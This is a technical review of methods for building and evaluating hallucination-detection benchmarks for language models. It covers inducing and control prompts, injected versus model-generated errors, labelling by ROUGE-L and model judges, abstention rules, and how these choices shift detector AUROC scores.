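Simhi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2024, on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected six answers to each question, one generated at a temperature of 0 and five sampled at 0.5. The prompt included three other questions with their answers as examples. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference exactly, and as unknown if none did. They set aside the questions that fell in between, which made up fewer than 6% of the total. The models knew about two thirds of the facts in TriviaQA and about one third of those in Natural Questions.

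A model can give six matching answers without knowing a fact firmly. If it answers correctly in 90% of random samples, the probability that it gets all five random samples right is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. The model would therefore make errors on some of the known facts if the same test were repeated with the same prompt.

Simhi and colleagues then asked about the known facts again, with four kinds of framing:

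- Truthful: an instruction to be accurate, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based."
- Persona: an introduction in a particular voice, for example from a hesitant user who apologises for asking.
- Alice-Bob: a story, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students taking a hard test. Bob, the weaker student, has to answer, and needs only half the marks to pass.
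- Realistic: text that a real user or developer might write, such as a request for help or a list of instructions for a knowledgeable assistant.

They used ten prompts each for the truthful, persona and realistic framings. The people they asked to rate the realistic prompts found them more neutral than prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The table shows how often the models gave a wrong answer about a fact they had known. Each range covers the three models.

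| Framing | Errors on known facts, TriviaQA | Errors on known facts, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |

For example, Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean at first, but placed it in the Pacific after an instruction to keep its replies grounded in facts.

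The story about Bob caused only slightly more errors than instructions to be truthful, so the content of the framing seems to matter less than changing the prompt at all. Some of the errors may come from reducing the number of examples in the prompt from three to one, and some from facts that the model had learned only weakly. For testing a detector, the exact cause matters less than having false answers to questions that the same model has answered correctly.

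To check that the known facts really were in the model, Simhi and colleagues changed its activations while it answered:

v′ = v + α(F − H)

Here v is a list of activations, F and H are its averages over correct and hallucinated answers, and α sets the size of the change. The change adds no outside information, so it should help mainly when the model already has the fact. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This difference supports the sorting of errors into known and unknown facts, though most errors in both groups remained.

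Different models mostly failed on different questions. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions that both models got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong. They counted only facts that both models knew. The similarity between models was 0.09 to 0.16. For comparison, two models that each make 100 errors and share 20 of them have a similarity of 20/180 = 0.11. The overlap is low but higher than chance, because two models that each fail on a random 5% of the questions would have a similarity of about 0.03, and at 10% it would be about 0.05. The overlap was higher between two framings within one model, with a similarity of 0.29 to 0.47.

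A list of questions that one model gets wrong under a framing is of little use for another model. The builder has to test what each target model knows and then ask it the framed questions.

The errors, some of which were high-certainty hallucinations, may still have something in common inside each model. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate hallucinated answers from correct ones, using activations from the 15th layer at the last token of the answer. They used up to 1,000 of each, 70% for training and 30% for testing. A probe trained on one framing lost less than 5% when they tested it on another. But all four framings use the same pool of trivia questions, so this is little evidence of whether a probe would work on false premises or invented entities. Larger and more recent models may also make fewer of these errors, or different ones.

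### Selecting prompts against particular models

If a builder keeps only the prompts that made one model fail, the set will be hardest for that model. TruthfulQA allows a check because Lin and colleagues filtered only part of it. They rated the truth of each answer from 0 to 1 and published the average for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones. For the largest GPT-3 model, the average for the 437 filtered questions is therefore (817 × 0.209 − 380 × 0.284) / 437 = 0.14, compared with 0.284 for the unfiltered ones.

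| Target model | Truth score, filtered questions | Truth score, unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, used for filtering | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 0.40 | 0.38 |

GPT-3 did half as well on the questions filtered against it as on the unfiltered ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-J and almost disappeared for GPT-2 and UnifiedQA. The unfiltered questions were still hard for all four models, so the misconceptions account for much of the difficulty. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports a similar gap for two other GPT-3 models. It adds that the version Lin and colleagues used for filtering is no longer available, which means nobody can extend the filtered set in the same way.

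Alansari and Luqman began with 1,500 Arabic questions, some translated from TruthfulQA, and removed 347 that were ambiguous, poorly sourced or otherwise unsuitable. They put the remaining 1,153 to 17 models and kept the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more questions based on the patterns they had seen, such as misleading assumptions and people with similar names, and did not test these on models before adding them.

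The HalluScore abstract says that the selection kept questions that consistently trigger hallucinations. This applies to at most 327 of the 827 questions, and for those, failure by three of 17 models was enough. About 45% of the questions are ordinary knowledge questions rather than trick questions, such as when the worm that causes schistosomiasis was discovered. A wrong answer to one of these may simply mean that the model lacks the fact.

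Hallucination rates on the finished set varied greatly between models. Noon, a small Arabic model, hallucinated on 85% of the questions, while GPT-5 hallucinated on only 25%, even though it was one of the 17 models used in the selection. Newer models do not always do better. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated on 80% of the questions and its older GPT-4o on 41%.

The models' errors overlapped more than in the experiments of Simhi and colleagues. Two Qwen models had a Jaccard similarity of 0.70, while GPT-5's similarity with most other models was below 0.35. But errors are much more common on HalluScore, so more overlap is expected by chance. Two models that each failed on a random 60% of questions, close to the Qwen models' rates, would have a similarity of 0.43. The Qwen models do share weaknesses, but part of their overlap comes from their high error rates.

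A set of prompts that induced hallucinations in an older model may induce few in a new one, because the new model may have learned the missing facts or trained on the questions, or because the set may depend on a quirk of the model used to select the prompts. A researcher should run all the prompts on the new model and report how many still induce hallucinations. If few do, adding prompts of the same type is better than keeping the old labels, which describe another model's responses.

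Builders can also automate the search with a program that varies a prompt, checks the target model's responses and keeps the variants that produce more errors. This can find weaknesses that people might not think of, but it carries the same risk of fitting the prompts to one model, and the resulting prompts may be very different from what people write.

### Induced and injected errors

All the methods above induce errors, meaning that the target model makes the errors itself. Besides trick questions, prompts about real but little-documented subjects can also induce errors. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) describes a set of such prompts, whose subjects were chosen because ChatGPT rarely hallucinated on common subjects.

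Other builders insert errors into true texts. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that natural hallucinations are harder to use because they are fairly rare, hard to predict, different for each model and expensive to label. A builder who inserts an error knows its position and the correct wording from the start. They built a benchmark of about 42,000 pairs of factual and hallucinated samples by instructing language models to change a name, alter a number or add a false detail. They also grade the errors from obvious to subtle, which would be hard to arrange with induced hallucinations.

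In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take true reference answers from TruthfulQA and have a language model add exactly one error to each. The model might change an entity, for example by moving Walt Disney's grave from Glendale to Pasadena. Other edits change the relation between two things or add an unsupported statement. ChatGPT wrote most of the hallucinated examples in HaluEval, an older English set of 35,000 samples, in much the same way. For each of the four languages in Halluverse-M3, two native speakers checked the edits. They rejected many in Turkish and Hindi, often because the model had made grammatical mistakes. If such mistakes remain in a set, a detector can find the altered answers by their grammar.

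TruthfulQA therefore exists in versions with induced errors and with injected ones. An error is induced when a model answers one of the questions with a myth. If another model changes Glendale to Pasadena, the error is injected, and the target model might never have made it.

The difference between injected errors and a model's own errors matters most for detectors that use probabilities or activations. Take the question "Where did fortune cookies originate?", to which GPT-3 gave the false answer "China". Suppose a target model gives "China" a probability of 0.9 and "Peru" a probability of 0.001, and treat each answer as one token. The perplexity of "China" is 1/0.9 = 1.11, and that of "Peru" is 1/0.001 = 1,000. A perplexity detector would catch "Peru" if someone injected it but miss "China", the error the model actually makes, so a test with injected errors would overstate how well the detector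 works.

Methods based on repeated sampling have a similar problem. If all the samples are "China", SelfCheckGPT gives "Peru" a high score because the samples contradict it, and gives "China" a low score. Semantic entropy is 0 in both cases because it is computed only from the samples.

A researcher can feed an injected answer through the target model to get activations, but the model is then reading text it would not have written. A probe trained on these activations may detect that mismatch instead of falsehood. Simhi and colleagues found that probes were better at detecting a model's own hallucinations when trained on a dataset built for that model than when trained on one that was not.

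Either kind of error can be used to test detectors that read only the finished text, but injected errors have the advantage of not depending on one model. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* that sets made from model outputs become outdated as new models replace old ones. They asked people to write 400 false or partly false responses to questions about images, then translated them to get 1,600 in four languages. Annotators agreed more on where the errors were in these responses than in responses from five models. Mickus and colleagues conclude that human-written errors are a workable substitute for model errors in testing detectors of this kind.

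Another option is to collect induced errors from several models. Labelling the responses of all 17 models to the 827 questions in HalluScore gave 14,059 examples. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) used some of these examples for a competition between detectors. In one of its tasks, the test responses came from models that did not appear in the training data, so a detector could not succeed just by learning one model's style. A perplexity detector or a probe still needs responses from its own target model.

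### Pairing inducing prompts with control prompts

A set that contains only inducing prompts may produce too few correct responses, especially with invented entities and unanswerable questions, where the good response is often an abstention. If the builder adds ordinary trivia to get more correct responses, a detector can score well by recognising the trick questions. Control prompts, which help with both problems, have the same topic and nearly the same wording as the inducing prompts but lack the part that causes the error.

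Lin and colleagues made controls by changing one to three words in a question. For "Where did fortune cookies originate?", the control is "Where did chocolate chip cookies originate?" GPT-3 falsely answered "China" to the first and correctly answered "the United States" to the second. A detector passes this test if it gives "China" the higher score. It cannot do so by recognising the topic or form of the question, because both questions are about cookies, have the same grammar and ask for a place.

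The iPhone question from HalluScore allows an even closer match. The inducing prompt is "On what date was the iPhone 9 released?" and the control could be "On what date was the iPhone 8 released?", which differs by one digit and has a correct answer, 22 September 2017. If the model answers both with a date and gets the iPhone 8 date right, the pair has one hallucinated and one correct response. If it says that there was no iPhone 9, the prompt has failed to induce an error and the pair cannot test the detector in this way.

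The control prompt can fail too. Lin and colleagues changed a question about crossing paths with a black cat so that the cat was white. GPT-3 predicted bad luck from the black cat but replied "I have no comment" about the white one, so the pair had no correct answer to compare against. A builder should therefore write more pairs than the test needs and run both prompts in each pair on the target model before counting the pair.

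Controls also help explain why a prompt induces errors. Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 failed because of the misconceptions or because of odd phrasing. Larger models were less truthful on the original questions but more truthful on the controls, which points to the misconceptions as the cause. Rewording the original questions barely changed the results, which also suggests that phrasing was not the main cause.

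A natural control for an invented entity is a real one of the same type, such as an animal from the database that supplied the parts of the false name. It should be similarly obscure, because if the control asks about dogs, a detector could separate the two prompts by how rare the name is. But a model may also make mistakes about an obscure real animal, so the builder needs reference facts to check its description. Real names also show whether a model refuses only when the entity is invented. Bang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models gave no information about invented medicines but also refused to discuss real ones.

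Framings need another kind of control, namely known questions that the model still answers correctly with the framing, so that the same introduction comes before both true and false answers. The original questions without the framing, which the model has already answered correctly, would be worse controls because a probe could separate the two groups by detecting the framing.

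## Labelling responses as correct, hallucinated or abstaining

Once the target model has answered the questions, an evaluator has to label each response. Having people read every response takes a long time, so most studies use either a program that compares words or a language-model judge. These methods disagree often enough to change which detector scores best.

### Exact match and word overlap

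Exact match accepts a response only if it is the same as a reference answer, usually ignoring capital letters and punctuation. It seldom accepts a false answer, but it rejects true ones that contain extra words, such as "in 1813" when the reference is "1813". It works best when the prompt gets the model to reply in a fixed format, as Simhi and colleagues did by showing it three short answers first. Even then, it can reject synonyms and spelling variants. For *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many communities, native speakers or a jury accepted some answers that exact match had rejected.

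Word overlap gives credit for partial matches. The usual measure is ROUGE-L, which dates from 2004 and was meant for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come in between. If this sequence has L words, the response n and the reference m, the score is:

ROUGE-L = 2L / (n + m)

This is the F1 version, the harmonic mean of L/n and L/m. It runs from 0 to 1, and the evaluator chooses a cut-off, such as 0.3, below which a response gets the label hallucinated. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give three examples of what can go wrong:

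| Reference | Response | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | Hallucinated | Correct |
| Relief (a feature of topographic maps) | Elevation | 0 | Hallucinated | Correct |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | Correct | Hallucinated |

The error in the first row is the most common. When the reference is one word, a true response of n words that contains it scores 2/(n + 1), which falls below 0.3 once n reaches six. Every such response of six or more words therefore gets the wrong label, however clear it is.

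Changing the ROUGE-L cut-off changes the limit on response length but doesn't remove it. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier detector studies that used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0, with 0.5 a common choice. At 0.5, a true response to a question with a one-word reference can have at most three words to be labelled correct. Another version of the score, L/m, ignores response length, but a response that lists several answers then passes if one of them is right.

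### Human labels and model judges

A judge compares meanings, so it can accept the sentence about Jane Austen and reject "23 episodes". Researchers measure how often a judge is right by comparing its labels with human labels.

Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 of Mistral 7B's responses to questions from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. They deliberately chose many responses on which ROUGE-L and their judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. The published figures correspond to 70 responses labelled hallucinated and 130 labelled correct, with refusals counted as hallucinated.

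| Method | Hallucinated responses flagged | Correct responses flagged | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off 0.3 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance would produce. The judge gave the same label as the people to 173 of the 200 responses, or 86.5%. Given how often each used the two labels, they would have agreed on 51.4% by chance, so kappa is (0.865 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.72.

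The two methods therefore caught the same number of hallucinations, but ROUGE-L raised four times as many false alarms. The paper's discussion of these results wrongly states that ROUGE-L has high precision and misses many hallucinations. The table shows the opposite, and the abstract is consistent with it.

ROUGE-L would look better on an ordinary sample, which would have fewer disagreements between the two methods. This sample does include some agreements, since both methods flagged 67 of the 70 hallucinated responses. Measured against the judge's labels for all responses to prompts without examples, ROUGE-L had an average precision of 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that the judge is right.

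Judges also do well on short answers in other studies. On the riddles, individual judges agreed with people at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, close to the agreement between people. Santilli and colleagues collected four human labels for each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5 7B. A larger Qwen model and AlignScore, a small model trained to compare texts, agreed with people better than did word overlap or methods that compare numerical representations of the two texts.

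Longer answers are harder to label, and judges tend to be too strict with them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's labels with people's on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and found that they agreed on 88.3%. The judge rejected 37.9% of the answers, and people considered more than a quarter of those correct. It accepted an answer that people considered wrong in only 0.9% of all cases. Many of the answers it rejected were true but less specific than the reference.

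An incomplete answer can be unhelpful without being a hallucination. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, used Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations. Lynx-70B's precision was between 0.36 and 0.57 because it also flagged refusals and omissions. GPT-5 therefore reread every flagged answer and labelled it as a contradiction, unsupported addition, omission, refusal or unclear. Only contradictions and unsupported additions were counted as hallucinations.

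A long answer can also contain both the right fact and a false one. Suppose a response says that *Pride and Prejudice* came out in 1813 and that Charlotte Brontë wrote it. Santilli and colleagues told their annotators not to use their own knowledge and to accept extra details that did not change the answer's meaning, so an annotator could accept this response. Li and colleagues instructed their judge to label invented facts as hallucinations, so it should reject the response. A study of long answers has to specify whether its labels apply to the requested fact or to the whole response.

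People and judges also disagree about responses based on supplied texts. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on five datasets, most of them dialogues. GPT-4's weighted F1 averaged 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing, but was only 0.66 on the question-answering part of HaluEval. A judge that works well on trivia therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on other material.

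### How the labels change a detector's results

Janiak and colleagues tested the same detectors against both ROUGE-L and judge labels. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, and were instructed to be as brief as possible. Each model gave one main answer per question at a temperature of 0.1, and ten further samples at 1.0 for the detectors that need them. The table shows AUROC on NQ-Open when the prompt contained no example answers. EigenScore measures how much the model's activations vary between samples, and eRank measures how many dimensions the activations spread over. The detectors in the last two rows use only length.

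| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of the main answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| Mean length of the samples | 0.890 | 0.643 | 0.825 | 0.654 |

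Perplexity on Mistral has the largest drop among the detectors, from 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference, 0.268, by the lower figure. The usual method is to divide by the starting figure, which gives 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for the 0.5 that random scores give. Measured from that baseline, perplexity's advantage fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

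The ranking of the detectors also changed. On Mistral, semantic entropy ranked below eRank, EigenScore and perplexity with ROUGE-L labels, but above all three with the judge's labels.

Much of this comes from ROUGE-L labelling only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open responses correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge. When the prompt included five example answers, Mistral's format was closer to the references and ROUGE-L labelled 20.9% correct. The gap for semantic entropy then shrank from 0.107 to 0.038, but perplexity's score still fell from 0.804 to 0.632.

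The paper concludes that performance drops steeply for all methods, but its results for Llama do not support this. On TriviaQA, the scores rose from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity and from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy. On NQ-Open, the score for perplexity hardly changed. So ROUGE-L labels can make a detector look worse as well as better.

The AUROCs may also overstate how well the weakest detectors perform. None of the published values is below 0.5, although many are very close to it, which suggests that Janiak and colleagues reversed any score that would have had an AUROC below 0.5. Someone using a detector without labelled data would have to know in advance whether high or low scores indicate hallucination.

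### Random and systematic labelling errors

Santilli and colleagues explain why wrong labels can raise an AUROC. They first consider errors unrelated to the detector's score. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of responses labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated. Their result simplifies to:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

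If a and b are both 0.9, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 will have a measured AUROC of 0.78, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 will have a measured AUROC of 0.70. Both values move towards 0.5, but the better detector still has the higher value. Wrong reference answers have the same effect if they are unrelated to the detector's score.

In the sample of 200 responses, ROUGE-L had a = 30/33 and b = 67/167. If its errors were random, they would reduce an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.61. But perplexity on Mistral did much better with ROUGE-L labels than with the judge's, so ROUGE-L's errors must have been related to perplexity, probably through response length.

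Santilli and colleagues show that this kind of error distorts comparisons between detectors. If a labelling method wrongly rejects long responses, a detector that gives long responses high scores gets credit for predicting the labelling errors, while a detector whose scores are unrelated to length does not. Collecting more responses makes the measured AUROC more precise but does not remove the distortion.

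If the language model that labels the responses is also part of the detector, it may make the same mistakes in both roles and inflate the detector's AUROC. The evaluator can reduce this risk by labelling the responses with a model from a different family.

### Response length as a baseline

With ROUGE-L labels, the length of the main answer had a higher AUROC on NQ-Open than any detector in the table, for both models. This is weak evidence that length is related to hallucination, because ROUGE-L penalises long responses. With the judge's labels, length still did better than chance. The false answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with a mistake then elaborates on it.

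Length did better when the prompt included five example answers. The table shows average AUROCs over the three question sets, with the judge's labels.

| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of the main answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between samples | 0.751 | 0.610 |

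Mean length beat perplexity and EigenScore on Mistral but beat neither on Llama. The paper says length measures rival or exceed semantic entropy. On average, the length measures came close to it, and they exceeded it only in individual cases, such as Mistral on SQuAD, where mean length had an AUROC of 0.705 and semantic entropy had 0.698.

Some detectors may owe much of their performance to response length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. A detector that correlates highly with length may still measure something else, and comparing responses of similar length would show how much of its performance doesn't depend on length.

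Santilli and colleagues found length less informative. In their experiments, length baselines were competitive with word-overlap labels but came last with labels from a judge. Their prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence, so an uncertain model had less room to give a long answer. They also used mostly different models. Since the usefulness of length varies so much between set-ups and measuring it takes almost no computation, every detector test should include it as a baseline.

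Janiak and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they repeated the sentences in Mistral's responses without adding any facts. The AUROC, measured with ROUGE-L labels, rose on all three question sets:

| Question set | Original | One repetition | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

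The paper does not name the detector used in this experiment. The starting values on NQ-Open and TriviaQA match those of perplexity, but the SQuAD value does not.

Repeating a response lowers its ROUGE-L score and can change its label. "It was in 1813" has four words and scores 2/5 = 0.40 against the reference "1813", so it counts as correct. Written twice, it has eight words and scores 2/9 = 0.22, so it counts as hallucinated. After several repetitions, only the shortest responses still count as correct, and a detector whose score is related to length can easily separate them from the rest without being any better at finding false answers.

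### Rules for abstentions

"I don't know" is neither correct nor false, and studies differ in how they treat it. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions when computing the AUROC. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a study of detectors based on attention patterns, counts "I don't know" as correct when the prompt is about an invented entity.

The choice can matter more than the detector. Suppose that a test has 60 correct, 25 wrong and 15 abstaining responses, and that a wrong response outranks a correct one 75% of the time. If the evaluator drops the abstentions, AUROC is 0.75. If they count as hallucinations, AUROC depends on p, the share of cases in which an abstention outranks a correct response:

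AUROC = (25 × 0.75 + 15 × p) / 40

The result is 0.54 with p = 0.20 and 0.83 with p = 0.95, even though the detector separates wrong answers from correct ones equally well in both cases.

If abstentions count as correct, AUROC depends on q, the share of cases in which a wrong response outranks an abstention:

AUROC = (60 × 0.75 + 15 × q) / 75

This gives 0.64 for q = 0.20 and 0.79 for q = 0.95. Giving abstentions low scores now helps a detector, whereas it hurt the detector when abstentions counted as hallucinations.

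Detectors score abstentions differently. If a model says "I don't know" in all its samples, semantic entropy is 0. Perplexity is also low if the model tends to abstain in the same words. But a probe may give the response a high score, because the activations can reflect that the model lacks the fact. Two detectors that are equally good at finding false answers could therefore rank in either order, depending on how abstentions are labelled.

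Counting refusals as hallucinations hardly affects the best-known result of Janiak and colleagues. Mistral refused only 72 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt had no examples. Without those refusals, the judge-based AUROC of 0.584 for perplexity would be between 0.57 and 0.60, whatever the refusals' perplexity scores were. But Llama refused 692 of the same questions when the prompt had five examples, and these refusals were 27% of the responses counted as hallucinated. Without them, its perplexity AUROC of 0.767 could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.

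Dropping abstentions is the best of these rules for testing whether detectors find false statements in answers to ordinary factual questions, because an abstention contains no false statement. The study should also report how many abstentions it dropped.

Excluding abstentions from the AUROC is a problem when nobody knows the answer to a question. In one example from Li and colleagues' instructions to the judge, the question is about the core temperature of the planet Kepler-186f. The acceptable answer is "Unknown", and the model replies that it does not have enough data. This is probably the best possible response, but the instructions label it an abstention, so the AUROC excludes it.

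The same instructions list "I have no comment" as an acceptable answer to the question about the richest person who did not finish high school. A judge could label that response correct because it matches the list, or an abstention because it gives no answer. Evaluators should remove the phrase from the list before labelling responses, and do the same with TruthfulQA.

### Labels for inducing prompts

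Correct, hallucinated and abstaining are not enough for prompts with a false premise. A response can reject the premise and still give a false answer, or decline to answer without noticing that the premise is false. Four labels cover most cases, as these responses to "On what date was the iPhone 9 released?" show:

| Label | Example response | Treatment in the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bait taken | "Apple released it on 14 September 2018." | Hallucinated |
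| Premise corrected | "There was no iPhone 9. Apple went from the 8 to the X." | Correct |
| Abstained | "I don't know the release date." | Left out and reported separately |
| Partly corrected | "Apple never officially used that name, but the iPhone 9 came out in 2018." | Hallucinated if a false claim remains, otherwise correct |

The last label needs the most care. A model asked about the iPhone 9 might reply only that the iPhone 8 came out on 22 September 2017. This is true, but the user may not realise that the iPhone 9 does not exist. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a graded scale for a similar problem, in which models are asked to prove false mathematical statements. A response gets three points for saying that the statement is false, two for making clear that its proof covers only a corrected version, and one for proving a corrected version without pointing out the change.

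A response can also reject a false premise but replace it with another error. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) includes a response explaining that David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1998, not 1999. If the model had instead said 1997, not 1999, the right label would be "partly corrected" and the response would count as hallucinated.

The judge therefore needs an explanation of what is wrong with the premise and what is true. *Cancer-Myth* (2025), a set of patients' questions with false assumptions, provides one for each question. For example, one question assumes that the hepatitis B vaccine can help someone recover from liver cancer, and the note explains that the vaccine is preventive and does not treat existing cancer. Without such a note, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge and may make the same mistake as the target model.

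*The Map of Misbelief* counts abstentions about invented entities as correct, which gives the test enough correct responses. But a detector could then score well by recognising the phrase "I have no information", even if it cannot tell a true description from a false one. Control prompts about real entities are a better source of correct responses.

### How well judges label these responses

Several recent studies compare model judges with people on false-premise questions. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tests models that read both images and text. Its annotators labelled 360 responses from 20 models. A response counted as a correction if it identified the premise as false or clearly repaired it, and as a non-correction if it answered while accepting or ignoring the premise. Kappa was 0.86 between the two annotators, 0.83 to 0.86 between an annotator and a judge, and 0.96 between the two judges, GPT-5.4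 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges' higher agreement may mean that they share some errors, so a second judge is not a substitute for human labels.

*From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* reports an even higher kappa of 0.94 between the judge and human annotators, on a sample of 100 responses from a study that includes TruthfulQA and two false-premise sets. However, this figure excludes responses on which the two annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest ones.

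*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) reports lower agreement on questions about cities. Kappa was 0.72 for questions that required finding information and 0.62 for trap questions with a false premise. In 44 cases, the person and the judge disagreed about which kind of error endorsing the premise was. These disagreements would not affect an AUROC, because both kinds of error count as hallucinated. Across all questions, the judge gave the more severe label in 65% of the disagreements.

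Judges can also confuse mentioning a false claim with asserting it. For example, "Smashing a mirror does not bring seven years of bad luck" mentions the myth but denies it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines this mistake in a system where several language models work together and one may report another's error. Three new judges labelled 10,992 items, deciding separately whether each false claim was asserted and whether it was mentioned at all. The original judge's flags agreed better with the mention labels (kappa 0.65 to 0.72) than with the assertion labels (0.36 to 0.41), so it had mostly been detecting mentions. Humans have not yet checked the new labels, but the result is a good reason to include corrected myths among a judge's test cases.

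Results for abstentions vary more, partly because studies define them differently. In *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), abstentions include any response that expresses uncertainty or points out what makes a question unanswerable. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, matched the human labels on 88% of a sample. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports 96% with a definition that explicitly includes pointing out a false premise. Under either definition, "There was no iPhone 9" would be an abstention, so an evaluator who reused these judges and excluded abstentions would lose the best responses to false-premise questions.

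The most common mistake is to treat a hedged answer as an abstention. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), an automatic labeller marked 43 of 100 responses as abstentions, while people marked only 33. Its precision was 0.70 and its recall was 0.91. Most of its false positives came from giving too much weight to hedging language. Some of the responses discussed missing information at length but still ended with a definite answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), an automatic judge and a person agreed on 84% of 100 responses to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labelled the response an abstention.

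Labelling a hedged answer as an abstention can bias a detector test. If a false answer begins with "I'm not certain, but", the judge may label it an abstention, and the evaluator then drops it. The model was probably unsure of that answer, so a detector based on uncertainty would have had a good chance of catching it. The model was more confident in the hallucinations that remain, so the detector appears worse than it is. To prevent this mistake, the grading prompt in *Over-Searching* includes an example of a response that names Barack Obama's daughters correctly but adds that the model would have to double-check, and the response still counts as correct.

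Clear instructions can make a judge's labels much more accurate. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents abstain when they should. Two of its authors reviewed the judge's labels over three rounds and revised its instructions, because it had at first missed partial abstentions, in which an agent refuses one step but completes the safe ones. After the revisions, the judge disagreed with the majority of three annotators on only 4 of 200 items, all of which it labelled as abstentions and the majority did not.

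Adding labels also increases disagreement, even between people. The annotators of the riddles generally agreed on whether an answer was correct, but their kappa for 13 types of error was only 0.31, or 0.41 with partial credit when annotators chose different types that carry the same score. An evaluator who uses the four labels for prompts that induce hallucinations should measure agreement on each label separately. If people cannot reliably tell partly corrected responses from the others, the evaluator can calculate the AUROC once with those responses and once without them.

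## What a detector's score should do on each kind of set

With the labels in place, an evaluator can check whether the high scores go to the right responses. For a detector that is meant to find false statements, the scores should look like this:

| Prompt | Response | Wanted score |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable: "Who was the third president of the United States?" | Correct: "Thomas Jefferson" | Low |
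| | Wrong: "James Monroe" | High |
| Inducing: "On what date was the iPhone 9 released?" | Takes the bait: "14 September 2018" | High |
| | Corrects the premise: "There was no iPhone 9" | Low |
| | Abstains: "I don't know" | Low |
| Control: "On what date was the iPhone 8 released?" | Correct: "22 September 2017" | Low |
| | Wrong: "22 September 2016" | High |

Abstentions have a row here, even though the AUROC excludes them, because flagging "I don't know" as a probable falsehood is a false alarm. The evaluator can report the number of flagged abstentions separately.

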